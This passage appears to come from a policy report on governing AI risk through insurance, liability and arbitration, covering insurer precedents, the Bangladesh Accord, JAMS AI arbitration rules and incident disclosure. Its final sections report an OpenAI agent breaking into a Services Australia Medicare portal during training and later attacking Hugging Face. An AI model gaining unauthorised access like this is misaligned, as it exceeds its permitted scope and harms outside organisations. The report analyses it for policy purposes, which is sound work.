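Supporters of private regulation expect insurers to do better than the example suggests. Rune Kvist, an AIUC founder, thinks government regulation is "hard to get right" and notes that AI companies are already retreating from voluntary commitments (Fortune, 2025). An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to study them, and it can change its requirements faster than a legislature can change the law.

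*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC, gives several precedents for insurers promoting safety. Insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment that could start fires. From the 1980s, American anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers pooled confidential claims to find out what was killing patients, and insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who followed the resulting advice. Deaths under anaesthesia fell about tenfold in two decades, to roughly 1 in 100,000 patients by the 1990s, though better equipment and training also contributed.

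Injured patients could sue anaesthetists, so insurers gained financially from preventing deaths. According to the report, factory inspections similarly helped halve injury rates after the law had clarified employers' liability and required insurance for workers. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes criticism that AIUC profits if demand for specialist AI cover grows. That financial interest does not invalidate the historical evidence, but the evidence supports insurance combined with liability more than insurance alone.

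Scarce data is one obstacle to pricing AI risks. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims may be of little use in predicting losses from next year's agents. They propose pricing policies partly on test results. That could work if firms with better scores have fewer losses, but insurers will need claims data to check this. Many underwriters may not yet understand the risks they are insuring. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a separate survey reported mature controls on autonomous agents.

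If one insurer pays for safety research, its competitors can use the results for free. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to share incident data and research, but they concede that insurers will keep such information to themselves by default.

Correlated losses are harder to manage. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 customers use the same model and a single fault would trigger every claim, the expected annual payout is still $10 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion in one year out of a hundred, on average. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

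One recommendation is that insurers exclude, for now, losses from failures of upstream model providers. An insurer may need this exclusion to stay solvent. But it would leave faults that only a developer can fix uncovered, so the insurer of a hospital or an integrator would have little reason to press for better models.

Losses from the largest disasters exceed what any private insurer could pay. If a developer had $2 billion of cover and caused $100 billion of damage, its insurer would pay 2% of the loss and would base its price and safety demands on that share. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for catastrophes above about $50 billion, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism, and think governments will have to bear most of that risk.

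Some scholars think insurance has the most potential to improve safety where losses could be catastrophic. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses the example of nuclear power to argue that insurers facing rare but enormous losses will fund safety research, monitor their customers and lobby for stricter rules. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers are most likely to improve safety where catastrophes could hurt outsiders, because firms' own safety incentives are worst there. It proposes requiring AI developers to buy cover, perhaps through a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. Members would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to inspect the others. But developers that can avoid paying for a catastrophe have little reason to join voluntarily, so the proposal depends on a legal requirement to insure.

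## Arbitration clauses and who can enforce a safety promise

Liability insurance matters only if someone can bring a claim, and a contract's dispute clause often determines whether that is practical. The clause can send disputes to a private arbitrator, set the city where they are heard, limit the documents each side must hand over and keep the outcome secret. The same safety promise can therefore be much easier to enforce under one contract than under another.

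### How the Bangladesh Accord worked

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Foreign clothing brands bought from the factories inside but had no contract with the workers. The next month, brands and trade unions signed the legally binding Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh.

Independent engineers inspected the factories, published their reports and set deadlines for repairs. Each brand had to make its suppliers meet the deadlines, and had to negotiate terms that let them afford the repairs. A supplier that refused could lose the business of every brand that had signed. Disputes went first to a committee of brand and union representatives, and then to binding arbitration if either side wanted it. A winning union could ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award under the New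 York Convention, a treaty on foreign arbitration awards that most countries have joined.

When the first Accord ended in 2018, its engineers had inspected more than 1,600 factories. By the Accord's own count, the factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

### Two cases in The Hague

In 2016 two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought claims against two fashion brands. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, administered both cases. According to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*, the dispute was about whether the brands had required suppliers to finish repairs on time and had made the repairs affordable for the suppliers.

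The two brands argued that the tribunal shouldn't hear the claims. The tribunal rejected that objection in September 2017, in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017). One brand settled that December on undisclosed terms, and the other agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million. The law firm LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018) relays the unions' statement that the settlements would ensure repairs at over 200 factories and provide $300,000 for a fund to support workers.

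The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, after the brands had met the settlement terms, according to IndustriALL (2018). Because the cases settled, the tribunal never decided what a brand must do to make repairs affordable. The law firm Freshfields reports that the tribunal also kept the brands' names confidential and released only limited information about the proceedings.

### Why the unions could enforce it

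Like the patient in the hospital example, the garment workers bore the physical risk but were not parties to the supply contracts. The Accord gave their unions a right to enforce the brands' promises, and the unions had the money to bring a case and a reason to win it. A brand's ordinary contract with a factory might also require safe buildings, but a brand that wants cheap shirts quickly has little reason to enforce that term.

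The unions also had evidence before any dispute began. An engineer's report might list a missing fire door and the deadline for installing one, and a later inspection would show whether the factory had met it. The unions could then prove that the repair was late without the brand's internal emails. Publishing the reports also let workers and other buyers see the hazards without waiting for a case.

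It is harder to tell how much the threat of arbitration contributed to the repairs. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable right to bring claims. The Alliance also inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that failed to make repairs, and in 2018 it reported that its factories had completed more than 90% of the work. The programmes covered different factories and each measured its own progress, so the figures don't show which was better. But they suggest that inspections and the threat of losing customers could get many repairs done without giving unions a right to bring claims.

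That right probably matters most when a brand fails to act, as the unions alleged in the two cases. There were only two cases in five years, which could mean that the threat of arbitration made other brands comply, or that arbitration was too slow and expensive to use more often.

Critics raised other problems. Factory owners had to carry out the repairs but weren't parties to the Accord, and many complained that brands demanded safer buildings without paying more for clothes. Many factories missed their original deadlines. The Accord also left out factories that made clothes only for brands that hadn't signed.

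A transitional agreement replaced the first Accord in 2018. In 2020 a Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections, with factory owners on its board alongside brands and unions. In 2021 brands and unions signed a new International Accord, which kept binding arbitration and allowed the programme to expand to other countries, and the programme has since added Pakistan.

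### The JAMS clause for AI disputes

JAMS is one of the main US providers of arbitration and mediation, according to Practical Law's *JAMS AI Arbitration Rules and Protective Order*. In 2024, JAMS published rules for disputes about AI and a model clause that firms can copy into contracts. The rules define AI as a machine-based system that can complete "tasks that would otherwise require cognition" (JAMS, 2024), which is broad enough to include a pocket calculator.

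Like other dispute terms, the rules create no safety duties. But if the integrator had promised the hospital the 72-hour notice or the tests before each update in their contract, an arbitrator could order it to keep the promise as well as pay damages. In an emergency, JAMS will usually appoint a temporary arbitrator within 24 hours, and that arbitrator could order the integrator to stop using a faulty version while the case continued.

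The most unusual rule limits who can inspect the AI system. A party that has to disclose its model, software or training data shows them only to experts, in a secure environment that the party sets up, and the experts can't take anything away. If both sides ask, the arbitrator chooses the experts, preferably from a list that JAMS keeps, and the two sides normally split the cost. A *protective order*, which restricts what people may do with confidential information from the case, applies unless the parties agree on a different one.

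In the hospital's case, an expert could feed the same patient records into the model and see whether it made the same mistake. But the expert would need the version that wrote the faulty letter, and the inspection rule doesn't require anyone to have kept it. Also, if the hospital's claim is against the integrator, the integrator can produce its own software but may have no access to the developer's model. The arbitrator can consider a request to add the developer to the case or issue a subpoena, but has limited power over a firm that never agreed to arbitrate.

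The rules also limit requests for ordinary documents to those "directly relevant" to the dispute. Each side can question only one of the other side's witnesses under oath before the hearing, unless the arbitrator allows more. These limits save money when both sides know what happened. They are less helpful to a hospital that knows a letter was wrong but not whether the cause was a model update, a disabled filter or the integrator's instructions.

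| | Bangladesh Accord | JAMS AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who can bring a claim | Unions and brands that signed | Parties to the arbitration agreement |
| Who collects safety evidence | Independent engineers, before any dispute | The parties and their experts, after a dispute starts |
| Are safety findings public? | Yes, for each factory | No, unless the parties agree or the law requires it |
| Are the firms in a dispute named? | Not in the two cases so far described | No, with the same exceptions |

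There is little evidence about how often parties use the rules. JAMS received nearly 22,000 new cases in 2025, but that total covers every kind of dispute. Outsiders can't count the AI cases because JAMS and the arbitrator keep proceedings confidential.

### Consumer terms and class actions

Business customers can try to negotiate a dispute clause, but consumers usually can't. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's US consumer terms required arbitration for most disputes and barred *class actions*, in which one lawsuit covers many people with the same complaint. New users had 30 days to opt out of arbitration. Anthropic's consumer terms at that time sent disputes to courts in San Francisco instead.

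A ban on class actions matters most when a fault does a little harm to a lot of people. Suppose an AI assistant makes a billing error that costs 100,000 users $50 each. The total loss is $5 million, enough to attract a law firm to a class action, but hardly anyone would spend weeks on an arbitration to recover $50. Lawyers sometimes respond by filing thousands of individual claims at once, which can leave the company owing large arbitration fees.

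A regulator could still go to court, as in the Waffle House case, and so could the patient if the law gave her a claim against the developer.

### Speed and secrecy

Supporters of arbitration for AI disputes emphasise speed, flexibility and the protection of trade secrets. In an article on the JAMS website, O'Neal and Artigliere point out that companies in AI disputes are especially worried about exposing their systems and algorithms. A developer may let an expert examine its model in a secure room even if it would fight for months to keep the same material out of a public court.

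JAMS sets a short timetable. The parties have up to 75 days after the first procedural meeting to gather evidence from ordinary witnesses, the hearing starts within another 60 days, and the arbitrator has 30 days after it closes to decide. That adds up to 165 days plus the hearing, though the arbitrator can extend the deadlines. The Accord cases, under different rules, took more than a year to settle.

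Expertise is another advantage of arbitration. JAMS proposes arbitrators it has approved for technical disputes, whereas a court may assign a judge who has never handled a software case. When the developer, the integrator and the hospital are in different countries, the New York Convention often makes an arbitration award easier to enforce abroad than a court judgment.

The main drawback of arbitration is that other people learn nothing from the case. Suppose an arbitrator finds that an update made the model leave drug allergies out of a hospital's discharge letters. Under the JAMS rules, the parties and their lawyers must keep "all details of the Arbitration and the Award" confidential, except in court proceedings over the award or where the law requires disclosure. The hospital could probably still warn others about errors that its own doctors had noticed. But it couldn't pass on the expert's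 finding about the cause, even to another hospital using the same model.

Secrecy also prevents lawyers from improving the clause. If every dispute over "appropriate testing" ends in a private award, lawyers drafting later contracts can't learn how arbitrators interpreted the phrase. Even a published award wouldn't bind later arbitrators.

The Accord tribunal published some of its orders with the brands' names removed. Awards in AI disputes, redacted the same way, would let lawyers see how arbitrators read a clause, but other hospitals would also need to know which model had failed. The hospital could ask for the right to disclose this when it signs the contract, because the JAMS rules let the parties agree on different procedures. The contract might keep the source code and patient records secret but let the hospital report safety faults to regulators and other customers, though a developer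 would have a commercial reason to refuse.

### The Medicare breach

A dispute clause does not help someone who has no contract. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was running inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It had been researching medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament.

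| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal had a vulnerability | 88 |

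OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information or patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and admitted that it should have handled its response better. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate.

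No known contract required OpenAI to notify Services Australia. The agent reached the portal over the internet during OpenAI's own training and evaluation, not while doing work for the agency. OpenAI used a public tip-off inbox, which also suggests that it had no agreed contact at the agency for such a notice.

Even a customer might not have been entitled to notice, because the notice duty in OpenAI's standard business terms doesn't cover an OpenAI agent breaking into the customer's own website.

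A 72-hour notice clause would have helped only partly. If the deadline had run from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived. But the agency would still have gone 54 days without knowing, because OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed its records. The clause would also have needed to require OpenAI to monitor its agents while they were running. And OpenAI would have had to make that promise to every organisation with a website, since it couldn't know in advance which ones its agents would enter.

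An agreement like the Accord might solve that last problem. Developers could sign one with a body that represents potential victims, and promise to monitor their agents and quickly notify anyone whose systems the agents enter. Outside inspectors could check the monitoring, and the body could take a developer to arbitration. But the brands signed the Accord under intense public pressure after more than 1,100 deaths, with unions ready to represent the workers. Website owners have no equivalent of a union, and the Medicare breach did little direct damage.

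Criminal law didn't fill the gap either. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), thought a prosecution for unauthorised access would be very difficult. An AI agent can't legally have intent, so prosecutors would have to prove the intent or knowledge of a person or company that may not have foreseen what the agent did. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI won't face criminal penalties.

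*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that, for now, companies mostly decide how, when and what to report after such breaches. Australia's review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It also suggested protections for companies that report promptly, because a developer that fears prosecution has a reason to keep quiet. The government accepted the recommendations and plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that could impose penalties.

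A statute can protect organisations that never signed a contract, but it can also have gaps. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), an OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was reportable under the Act, but future incidents may not be.
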